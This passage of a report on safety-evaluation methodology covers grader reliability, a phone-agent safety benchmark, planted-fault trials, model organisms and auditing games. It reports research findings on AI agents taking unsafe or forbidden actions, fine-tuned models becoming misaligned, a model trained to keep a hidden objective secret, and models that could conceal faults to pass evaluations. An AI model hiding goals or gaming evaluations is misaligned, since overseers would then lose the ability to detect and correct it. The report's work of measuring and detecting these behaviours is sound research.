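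The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks of harmful requests that all draw their categories from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, meaning a judge model together with its instructions, scale and examples. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and every scorer then graded every answer, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Because all the scorers graded the same answers, chance variation in what the models wrote could not explain differences between scorers on the same set of prompts.

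Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the share of each model's answers labelled unsafe varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scorer and 9.9 when they changed the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but they call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample was small.

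The scorers disagreed widely about the responses to one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions. The benchmark's own scorer, which uses an old, small judge model and treats a response as unsafe if it provides some level of answer, labelled 97% of the responses unsafe. The other four scorers labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. A scorer that labels 97% of responses unsafe is close to one of the dummies above, and running it on a few harmless responses would probably have revealed the problem.

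The remaining spread, from 12% to 45%, comes largely from different definitions. The JailbreakBench scorer, which gave the lowest figure, requires specific harmful details, while the HarmEval scorer tests whether the response raises an ethical concern. The crossed design compared the scorers only with one another, so it can't show which was right. Evaluators have to choose the definition that matches their claim and then check that the scorer applies it.

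The scorers disagreed most on borderline responses, so a set of known transcripts should contain many of them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe several kinds:

- A response explains how criminals exploit data breaches but gives no usable steps.
- The user asks how "I could" get someone's personal details by telephone, and the answer is vague.
- The model discusses the ethics of a harmful scenario instead of refusing to engage with it.
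- The model refuses a request about race or politics and then explains the subject anyway.

Some subjects need more of these cases than others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how the benchmarks ranked the models within each category of harm and found an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. They also cite earlier work in which an apology at the start of a response shifted a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Evaluators can test for this by adding an apology to a known harmful response and checking whether the label changes.

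People also disagree about borderline cases. When Tang and colleagues had two people independently label phone agents' actions, the two agreed on 86% of 158 typical cases and 85% of 40 borderline ones. A third person settled the disagreements. A transcript that careful readers can't agree on is a poor test of the grader's accuracy, so it is better to report such cases separately. Evaluators also need to test the grader again when they evaluate newer models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that a judge tuned to short refusals may misread the longer, more hedged answers that models now give.

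### Sort the runs into safe choices, unsafe choices and neither

Even an accurate grader gives a misleading total if it has only two labels and one of them is "harmless". The phone agent that made no payment because it couldn't read the screen is an example from PhoneSafety, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to separate harmlessness due to inability from caution.

PhoneSafety tests one decision at a time. People carried out tasks on real Android phones, producing 4,512 recordings across more than 130 Chinese apps. Tang and colleagues then selected 700 moments from the recordings where the next action could be safe or unsafe. In some, the user has asked for something harmful. In others, the agent should check with the user before paying or sending a message, deny an unnecessary permission, avoid a deceptive button, or stop before doing more than the user asked.

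The agent sees the instruction, its recent actions and the current screen, and proposes one action. Each moment comes with a specified safe action and a specified unsafe one. If both are taps on the screen, the position of the agent's tap decides which it matches. An action that matches neither goes into a third group, which holds taps in the wrong place, aimless scrolling and garbled output. Tang and colleagues could score 684 of the moments automatically, with these results for eight agents:

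| Agent | Harmless | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 85.8% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
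| MAI-UI 8B | 71.5% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 65.2% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 58.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

The "harmless" column combines safe actions with those that were neither safe nor unsafe, as a test that looks only for harm would. On that measure, the small agent AutoGLM 9B comes second, less than two points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude took the safe action in 396 of the 684 moments, compared with only 130 for AutoGLM. When AutoGLM took either the safe or the unsafe action, it took the unsafe one a third of the time (65 of 195), compared with 12% for Claude (54 of 450). Claude's harmless score also overstates how often it acted safely, since 37% of its harmless actions were neither safe nor unsafe.

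AutoGLM's results by type of moment suggest that its harmlessness came from inability. All but one of its 65 unsafe actions were responses to harmful instructions. If the safe response was to end the task, any readable action that continued it counted as unsafe, so the agent could fail without finding a particular button. The 77 deceptive screens did require finding one, and AutoGLM took neither the safe action nor the unsafe one on any of them.

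General ability did not predict caution. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (52.8% and 53.0%), though Claude's score used a looser tolerance for where its taps landed. When they took a relevant action, MobileAgent chose the safe one 31% of the time and Claude 88%.

It is less clear that "neither" reflects inability, because the group could also contain sensible actions that the benchmark's designers had not listed. Tang and colleagues looked for evidence in three ways.

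They first compared the results with the agents' scores on ordinary phone tasks. Across the eight agents, those scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how often an agent took either relevant action, but only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. So the agents that often took neither action were mostly the ones bad at using phones.

Next, they removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments and tested five models. Without the screenshots, the models took neither a safe nor an unsafe action 77% of the time on average, up from 35%. Their unsafe actions fell from 13% to 4%, and their safe actions fell from about 52% to 19%. A test that measured only unsafe actions would therefore have rated the models as safer when they couldn't see the screen.

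Finally, they looked for safe actions in the "neither" group. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent had asked the user what to do when the listed safe action was something else, such as pressing a button. Counting all 98 as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 points and left the ranking unchanged. This check covers only one kind of unlisted safe action, so the group may contain others.

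A further experiment shows that the size of this group doesn't depend only on ability. Tang and colleagues gave the models a new prompt that let them act without asking when the user's instruction already gave enough authority. The share of cases in which the model did neither rose from 30% to 46.5% for Gemini and from 38% to 51.5% for Claude, while it fell slightly for GPT-5.5. A rule about permission shouldn't change how well a model can read a screen, so "no relevant action" is a safer name for the group than "incapable". Evaluators who want to know the cause have to read the transcripts.

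The same problem arises when a grader cannot read an agent's output. On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave valid output for only 116 of the 300 items, and its score of 32% covers just those. Its score would be 74% if all the invalid outputs counted as safe, and 12% if they all counted as successful attacks. For o3-mini, which gave valid output every time, the score is 87% either way. Wang and colleagues found that models with better scores on knowledge tests tended to produce more valid output, so leaving out invalid outputs affects weak and strong models differently. Publishing both extremes shows how much a model's score depends on how its invalid outputs are counted.

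Blocked attempts need their own label too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) expresses the chance that an agent does something outside its permitted limits as the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one evaluation that Bouke examined, the agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A grader that counted only completed actions would report a failure rate of 12%, while one that counted attempts would report 92%. If the claim is about what the model tends to do, the relevant figure is 92%.

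An evaluation that records only outcomes can also miss an agent's failed attempts to stop. Bouke describes a cybersecurity test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with an abort command. The command failed because of a mistake in the set-up, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

### Count the opportunities

Once evaluators know what happened in each run, they can work out how much a result with no failures rules out. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example leaves no security holes in the password-reset feature in 300 runs. If, in 210 of those runs, the web framework would have closed any hole automatically or the agent crashed before it reached the relevant code, then only 90 runs gave it an opportunity to leave one.

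Let *r* be the true rate at which the agent leaves a hole when it has the opportunity. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of seeing no holes in *n* of them is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A common convention is to treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so:

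*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If all 300 runs had offered an opportunity, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1%, just enough to support the earlier claim of fewer than 1 in 100. Only 90 did, so the limit is about 3.3%. A developer who divided by 300 instead would report less than a third of the correct limit. The actual rate may be far below the limit. If the agent leaves a hole, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

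It isn't always clear which moments to count. Suppose a phone agent went through PhoneSafety's 684 moments without one unsafe action but, like AutoGLM, took a relevant action in only 195 of them. The upper limit on its rate of unsafe actions is 0.4% if we count all the moments and 1.5% if we count only those with a relevant action. The first figure describes how often this agent, with its present weaknesses, would do harm. The second is a closer measure of its judgement, although the moments it could handle may have been the easy ones. If the evaluator publishes both counts, readers can use the one that fits their question.

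The grader's errors raise the limit further. If it catches only 60% of the holes, 90 opportunities provide about as much evidence as 54 would with a perfect grader, and the limit rises from 3.3% to 5.6%. The rule also applies when testing the grader. A grader that catches all 30 known unsafe transcripts could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones.

New scenarios provide more evidence than extra runs of old ones. Suppose the 300 runs came from 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and every run offered an opportunity. If the agent tends to do the same thing each time it meets a given scenario, there are only about 30 independent observations, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%. Several opportunities within one run have the same weakness, because an agent that decides early to behave well may stick to that decision.

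Above all, the limit holds only for situations like those in the test, and even a small change can matter. In PhoneSafety, Tang and colleagues translated the users' instructions from Chinese into English and left the screens as they were. Gemini's rate of unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 20.5%, and Claude's rose from 8.5% to 17.5%. A tight limit from the Chinese version would have been wrong for users who wrote in English.

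The number of attempts an agent is allowed is also part of the situation. More attempts give it more chances to go wrong, so a failure rate measured over ten attempts doesn't apply to 100. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking its limits and a 1% chance of finishing the task properly at each attempt, and either event ends the run. By Bouke's formula, it breaks its limits in about 9% of runs when allowed ten attempts and about 43% when allowed 100.

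Few evaluations publish enough detail for such calculations. Bouke examined 102 evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, that test whether agents exceed their limits, cheat, or stop when they should. Bouke uses "exposure" to mean the number of attempts an agent may make, not the number of opportunities, but counting opportunities would require many of the same records.

| What the evaluation recorded or released | Evaluations (of 102) |
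|---|---|
| Actions outside the agent's limits, or cheating | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these, each as an outcome of its own | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 11, and 12 more in part |
| Running out of attempts, separately from failing | 10, and 10 more in part |
| Whether the agent knew its limit on attempts | 10 |
| Step-by-step records of the runs | 20, and 6 more in part |

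Most of these 102 evaluations looked for harm, but only about a quarter treated a decision to stop as a separate result. They counted attempts in 17 different units, from single tool calls to minutes. None published everything needed to work out how the risk builds up over repeated attempts.

The counts are rough. Bouke did the first round of coding alone, and a second coder who checked 30 of the evaluations agreed on the unit of attempt only half the time. If a paper didn't mention blocked attempts or running out of attempts, Bouke recorded that it had not separated them. Counting every unclear case in the evaluations' favour raises the number that recorded safe stopping from 26 to 38, which is still well under half.

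Evaluators can fill most of these gaps in their own work by logging a few facts about each attempt. Bouke's list includes whether the agent tried something outside its limits, whether the attempt took effect, whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the run ended only because the agent ran out of attempts. If evaluators also note whether each run offered an opportunity, readers can calculate the limit themselves.

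## Plant known faults and measure how many the evaluation catches

Testing the grader and counting the opportunities each check only one of the things a pass depends on. To measure the detection rate of the whole evaluation, evaluators need models they know to be unsafe, and the practical way to get them is to make them on purpose. Software engineers have checked their own tests in a similar way since the 1970s, using a method called *mutation testing*, in which they plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch.

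### How mutation testing works

Like a safety evaluator, a programmer whose program passes every test has to worry that a faulty one might have passed too. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) gave an early account of a way to check. The programmer makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "less than" sign turned into "greater than". The programmer then runs the tests on every mutant and counts the mutants that fail. A mutant that passes every test may reveal a kind of mistake the tests would miss.

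*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the subject, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns *a* if *a* < *b*, and otherwise it returns *b*. Three mutants of this function give the following answers on two tests, where the right answer is 1 both times:

| Change | Test with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | Test with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "<" becomes ">" | 2 (caught) | 2 (caught) |
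| Always returns *b* | 1 (missed) | 2 (caught) |
| "<" becomes "≤" | 1 (missed) | 1 (missed) |

No test could catch the last mutant. It differs from the original only in which number it returns when the two are equal, so the output is always the same. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the count. The *mutation score* is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests catch. The first test alone would score 50%, and adding the second would raise the score to 100%.

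There is no general way to find equivalent mutants. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, showed that a fully automatic method of generating tests that catch every non-equivalent mutant would also determine whether a program and its mutants always give the same results. No procedure can determine that for most programming languages of interest. In practice, someone has to inspect the surviving mutants and decide which are faulty.

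Each mutant contains one small error, while real bugs can be much more complicated. The method therefore assumes that competent programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct. It also assumes the *coupling effect*, which means that tests that catch simple errors will also catch most complex ones. In an early experiment, tests that caught the single changes to a program also caught about 22,000 versions with several changes each.

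However, coupling can fail. Budd and colleagues proved that it holds for decision tables (lists of conditions with the actions to take) if each rule leads to different actions. For tables without that restriction, they found a set of eight test inputs that catches every mutant of one table but doesn't distinguish it from a second table that behaves differently on other inputs.

### Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

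The best-known test of these assumptions on real bugs is by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants of the same programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the bug. They then checked whether that test also caught mutants that the suite without it had missed.

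Mutants were linked to 73% of the bugs. A further 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the last 17% had no link to mutants. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. This relationship was stronger than the one between real bugs caught and *statement coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run.

For software, then, planted faults are a decent substitute for real ones, but a test suite with a perfect mutation score could still miss most of that last 17%. An earlier comparison also found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand were harder to catch than real ones. A detection rate measured on hand-made faults could therefore be too low as well as too high.

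The case for using planted faults is weaker for AI models. Nobody has hundreds of confirmed, naturally occurring unsafe models on which to repeat the study by Just and colleagues. The assumption about competent programmers doesn't carry over well either, because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and an unwanted goal that arises in training may not be a small departure from a safe model. A detection rate from planted faults is therefore best read as applying only to faults like the ones planted.

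### Proofs of specifications that say too little

In *formal verification*, engineers prove mathematically that a program or chip meets a written specification. A proof covers every possible input, but its value depends on the specification. For example, a chip that can never receive a request satisfies the rule "whenever a request arrives, the chip acknowledges it". Engineers call such a result *vacuous* and have tools to look for it. One common check is to replace part of the rule with something much more demanding and see whether the proof still succeeds.

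In January 2022, Notional Finance, a financial service that runs on a blockchain, found a flaw in one of its programs that would have allowed double spending. Engineers had formally verified the program, but part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof succeeded despite the bug.

Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, looked for gaps in the specifications of 52 textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and proved correct. For each algorithm, they had agents write a tiny test and try to prove from the specification alone that the test must succeed. For a sorting program, the test might be that 3, 1, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 3. If the specification is too weak to guarantee that, the proof fails.

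They found gaps in eight of the 52 specifications. One was for a hash table, which stores items in a fixed number of slots. The specification covered the results of adding an item successfully and of failing to add it, but did not limit when adding could fail. A program that refused every item would have satisfied it. The worst gap was in the specification for Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The specification fixed the sizes of the output lists and a few values in them, but did not require the links to connect the points or to have a low total weight.

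Most of the eight specifications were too weak rather than empty, and the agents later repaired them. Swamy and Lahiri caution that their tests are small and may have missed gaps in the other 44. They also suggest hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications, so the agents can't fit a specification to its test. The same precaution makes sense for planted faults in a safety evaluation.

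Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every vacuous result their tools report to be a problem. A rule about requests may be vacuous because the designers deliberately removed the requests. Similarly, if a sandbox blocks an AI agent's payments, the absence of payments is good evidence about the sandbox but no evidence about the agent's judgement.

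### A planted weakness in image classifiers

The closest precedent in machine learning comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. They test a defence by attacking it and report that it is robust if the attack finds few adversarial examples, but a weak attack can also find few when the defence is poor.

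Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built a test of whether an attack can find adversarial examples known to exist. For each image, they generate two sets of altered copies, one with slight changes and one with changes as large as the rules of the attack allow. They then replace the defended classifier's last layer with one trained to tell the two sets apart, and leave the rest of the classifier unchanged. The new classifier gives the original image one label and the heavily altered copies another, so at least one adversarial example exists and a sound attack should find it. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

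The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. In one of them, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. The cause was a coding error that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and let the attack run for longer, the attack scored a perfect 1.0 on the planted weakness. On the real defence, the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

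Another defence added a detector to reject altered images, but its designers evaluated it with an attack that ignored the detector. That attack failed the test too. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but it tried to change whatever label the classifier gave, even a wrong one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted weakness couldn't reveal this because the rebuilt classifier never starts with a wrong label. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing found it more than 75% of the time.

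Zimmermann and colleagues run a random attack alongside the real one. If the real attack does little better, its score means little. They also start with a planted weakness that is as hard to find as possible, then make it easier to find until the real attack succeeds nearly every time. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or reaches it only when the random attack does too. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

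### Planting faults in a language model

AI safety researchers have proposed calibrating alignment evaluations in the same way, by making models with known kinds of misbehaviour and reporting what share of them the evaluation catches. Which faults to plant depends on the claim. For the coding agent and its security holes, suitable models would be one that leaves holes in most tasks, one that rarely does, and one that does only under some condition, such as when a certain customer's name appears in the project. A model that flatters its users wouldn't help, because the claim isn't about flattery.

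The quickest way to plant a fault is with a prompt, which takes minutes. Evaluators use hidden instructions to tell the model to leave a flaw in its work and not mention it, then remove those instructions from the transcript before the grader sees it. However, the model may refuse, and sabotage on instruction may look different from sabotage that nobody asked for. Evaluators can instead train the model to have the behaviour. A model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour, so that researchers can test detection methods on it, is called a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

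Training a fault into a model can also damage the model in ways that distort the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6% of the time, but a third of its answers were incoherent. Models trained on texts such as bad medical advice were better test cases. They gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent answers less than 1% of the time.

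Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check whether a model organism shows the planted behaviour, is about as capable as the original model, and has natural-looking writing and internal activity. All 11 earlier projects in their comparison reported the planted behaviour, but none fully reported how well the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation. One published organism showed its planted behaviour 71% of the time but repeated itself endlessly when users asked it about anything else.

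Such damage can raise or lower a detection rate. Some training methods leave traces in the model's internals that almost directly reveal the planted behaviour, which would make it too easy to find. But among 19 organisms that Wang, Bau and Wallace studied, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, worked better on the less damaged ones. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the organism's score on a general knowledge exam.

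They make three recommendations for more realistic organisms. The first is to train on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) instead of having the model imitate examples. When they retrained 80 published organisms this way, the models recovered much of the conversational quality and natural reasoning they had lost. The second is not to mix in ordinary chat data without checking its effect, since that can do damage of its own. The third is to blend the trained model's internal weights, *W*, with those of the original:

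*W*(organism) = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(trained)

This is the original model at *q* = 0 and the fully trained one at *q* = 1. Values in between usually produce a more natural model than full training does, but with less of the planted behaviour. Evaluators can also use *q* as a convenient way to adjust the strength of the fault.

The next step is to confirm that the model has the fault. Some training runs fail to produce it, and the resulting model is the counterpart of an equivalent mutant. The check has to use different tasks and a different grader from the evaluation under trial. It should also include cases where the fault is not supposed to appear. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical models with biases such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested each model on pairs of cases that differed only in whether the triggering detail appeared. A model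 that makes the same diagnosis for everyone has a different fault from the one they intended.

The trial also needs two kinds of control. Unaltered models show how often the evaluation fails a model with no planted fault, and models given similar training on harmless material show whether the training itself causes failures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) illustrates why the second control matters. Earlier researchers had found that training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but that the effect largely disappeared if the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, a judge labelled 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the supposedly harmless security-course version. The original model gave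 no such answers. An evaluator who compared the insecure-code model only with the original would have concluded that the evaluation had detected the planted fault.

A different fault in the same study was easy to detect. After training on bad advice and code from four fields, the model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on the same amount of harmless material from four fields.

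The evaluators then mix the faulty models with the controls, give them neutral labels and hand them to people who don't know which is which. They need to fix the number of runs and the rule for failing a model beforehand, because otherwise they could keep testing the models they suspected until one failed. *SGHA* (2026), a study of AI-generated research problems, used a similar procedure when five AI judges scored competing methods. The researchers froze all the outputs first, hid which method had produced each one and matched outputs to methods only after the scoring.

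### A worked example

Suppose the evaluators plant one fault in each of 20 copies of the coding agent. The separate check finds that two of the copies behave normally, which leaves 18. The evaluation fails 14 of them, so the detection rate is 14/18, or 78%. Counting the two normal copies would have lowered the rate to 70%.

With only 18 planted faults, the 95% interval around the 78% runs from about 55% to 91% (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 270 planted faults. Copies made with the same recipe and similar data also tend to succeed or fail together, so evaluators can learn less from 18 of them than from 18 different faults.

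The total may hide large differences between types of fault:

| Planted fault | Planted | Harmless | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a hole in most tasks | 7 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 65% to 100% |
| Leaves a hole in about 1 task in 20 | 7 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 44% to 97% |
| Leaves a hole only when a trigger appears | 6 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |
| All | 20 | 2 | 14 of 18 | 55% to 91% |

The evaluators would have reported 100% if they had planted only the first kind of fault, and something closer to 40% if they had planted mostly triggered faults.

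With this measured detection rate and the earlier 20% prior and 5% false alarm rate, a pass lowers the chance that a new model is unsafe to about 5.5%. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. These figures assume that a real fault would be about as easy to catch as the planted ones.

### How often a faulty model must misbehave to be caught

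The strength of a fault matters because a model that rarely misbehaves may do nothing wrong during the test. Let *r* be the rate at which the faulty model misbehaves when it has an opportunity, and let *g* be the share of bad runs that the grader catches. At a single opportunity, the evaluation catches the model only if the model misbehaves and the grader notices, which has probability *rg*. It misses with probability 1 − *rg*. If the *n* opportunities are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *rg*)^*n*, so:

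P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − *rg*)^*n*

If a model misbehaves 1% of the time and the grader catches 80% of bad runs, *rg* is 0.008. The chance of catching the model is then 55% with 100 opportunities and 98% with 500. By the rule of three, adjusted for the grader's misses, evaluators need about 3/(*rg*) opportunities for a 95% chance, which is 375 here.

Evaluators can estimate *g* from transcripts with known labels, as long as these include enough serious cases. *MPIB* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, compared judge models on 300 cases whose labels human experts had checked. It gave priority to catching severe harm and penalised missed cases more than false alarms. It used half the cases to choose the judge and the other half to check that the judge hadn't won by luck.

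The formula gives the shape of a *dose-detection curve*, a graph with the strength of the fault along the bottom and the chance of detection up the side. With the same grader, some points on the curve are:

| Misbehaviour rate | Chance of detection, 100 opportunities | Chance of detection, 500 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 21% | 70% |
| 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 3% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

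The curve is nearly flat for very weak faults, climbs steeply and then levels off. Giving models more opportunities to misbehave moves the steep part towards weaker faults. The misbehaviour rate at which the evaluation catches, say, 95% of models is useful to publish, because the evaluation will probably miss faults much weaker than that. Faults that never show up in the test scenarios, such as those with a trigger the evaluators didn't think of, keep the top of the curve below 100%.

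A real curve doesn't start at zero either, because graders sometimes flag clean runs. If the grader wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000, and a single flag fails the model, then 39% of safe models will fail a 500-run evaluation. Evaluators can avoid this by having people check each flagged run or by requiring several flags to fail a model, though the second option makes weak faults harder to catch.

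Researchers have begun to vary the share of bad training data they use to plant a fault. In one exploratory experiment on a small budget, the experimenter trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was harmful. With open-ended questions, judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers only from the models trained on 100% harmful advice. An automated search then found better questions, many of which made the model choose between set options, raised the stakes or gave it an excuse to relax its standards. With these questions, the judges also flagged a meaningful share of answers from the models trained on 50% harmful advice.

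The models' internal activity differed at much lower doses. At a dose of 5%, the shift away from the activity of a model trained on good advice was already 28% as large as at 100%. This shift doesn't show that the low-dose models would do anything harmful, so the questions may have found little misbehaviour because there was little to find. The share of bad training data isn't the same as *r*, so evaluators who vary the data also need to measure how often each model misbehaves.

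Nadaf varied the strength of a planted fault without training, by adding a pattern associated with a reckless persona to the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model. At five increasing strengths, the judge labelled 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers misaligned. A random pattern of the same size produced no misaligned answers at any strength. These percentages already reflect the judge's misses, because they count only the answers it labelled misaligned. If each answer were an independent chance, an evaluation of 100 answers would catch the fault about 26% of the time at the second strength and over 99% of the time at the third.

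Above those strengths, the measured rate fell because the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent, and the model was starting to produce nonsense. At the next strength up, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. An evaluator who tried only a very high strength might therefore have underrated the evaluation.

The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that the researchers who discovered the effect of insecure code found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on a broader set of 48. The chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer in twenty independent answers would be 99% at the first rate and 71% at the second. Evaluators therefore have to measure the dose curve again when they change the scenarios.

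### When the model may notice the trial

Mutation testing works on ordinary code partly because a program doesn't behave better when it detects a test, but a language model might. This alone doesn't invalidate the measurement. If a model with a planted fault behaves well in the evaluation, and the separate check has shown that it misbehaves elsewhere, the trial correctly counts as a miss.

The bigger difficulty is that most models with planted faults have no reason to hide them, while a dangerous model might. An evaluation that catches 90% of models that misbehave openly could catch almost none that conceal their misbehaviour. Evaluators can plant concealment too, by training a model to pass the evaluation while misbehaving in scenarios that the evaluation doesn't contain. If the training succeeds, it shows that a model can pass without being safe. If it fails, that is some evidence that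 concealment is hard, though a more capable model might manage it.

The check for harmless copies has the same weakness, because a model that recognises the evaluation may recognise the check too. The model's fault would then look absent, and the evaluators would drop that copy from the count. It helps to make the check look as different from the evaluation as possible and to publish the result with and without the dropped copies. In the worked example, the result is 70% with them and 78% without them.

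Trials of the grader alone avoid the problem because finished transcripts can't change, but they test only the last step of the evaluation. Researchers have also run planted-fault trials on whole alignment audits, and on ability tests with models trained to underperform.

### Who checks the checker

Every step so far relies on some other measurement. The separate check needs its own grader, and that grader needs transcripts that somebody has labelled. The worst mistake is to use the same grader for the check and the evaluation. If it can't detect a certain kind of hole, the four copies that the evaluation missed in the worked example would also look harmless in the check. The evaluators would drop them and report catching 14 out of 14.

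Lahiri (2026) describes a similar problem in formal verification, where it is still hard to validate a specification without an *oracle*, an independent source of right answers. In practice, the chain of checks ends with cases simple enough for people to judge by looking. Anyone can see that sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3, and a missing password check in ten lines of code is nearly as obvious.

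*SGHA* tested its five AI judges before using them to score anything real. The test examples included vague or overly broad ideas that deserved low marks and well-founded problem statements that deserved high ones, to check whether each judge applied the marking scheme in the right direction.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the references in AI-written text were real. The researchers committed in advance to using the judge only if its answers matched at least 90% of the labels they had made by hand without seeing those answers. The judge matched 96%, but the researchers then realised that a judge that called every citation real could have scored just as well.

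So the researchers ran a second check on 150 citations, chosen to include many more fabricated ones. When the judge overruled a stricter automatic checker and labelled a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it labelled a citation fabricated, it was right 48 times out of 60. The check also found errors among citations that the judge had never examined, because the automatic checker had already accepted them as real. Only 12 of the 20 sampled from this group were correct, so the researchers had the judge review the group.

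## What planted-fault trials of alignment audits have found

An *alignment audit* is a broad investigation of a model for unwanted goals or behaviours, usually before its developer releases it. Auditors talk to the model, put it in simulated situations and sometimes study its internals or its training data. When they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because nobody can list in advance everything they should have found. Since 2025, researchers have tested audits through *auditing games*, in which they give auditors models with faults that only the researchers know about.

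### The hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, even when this did not serve the user. They also trained it to keep this goal secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

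This suggests that outside auditors who can only chat with a model may miss what insiders would find. But if one of the four teams was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also used only one model, which had a fault. A team that suspected a hidden goal in every model would not have been penalised, so the game gives no false alarm rate.

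Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because people who have played once know the answer. Researchers released an open copy of the hidden-objective model in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, but anyone who has read about the game already knows what to look for. An automated auditor can start each game with no memory of earlier ones.

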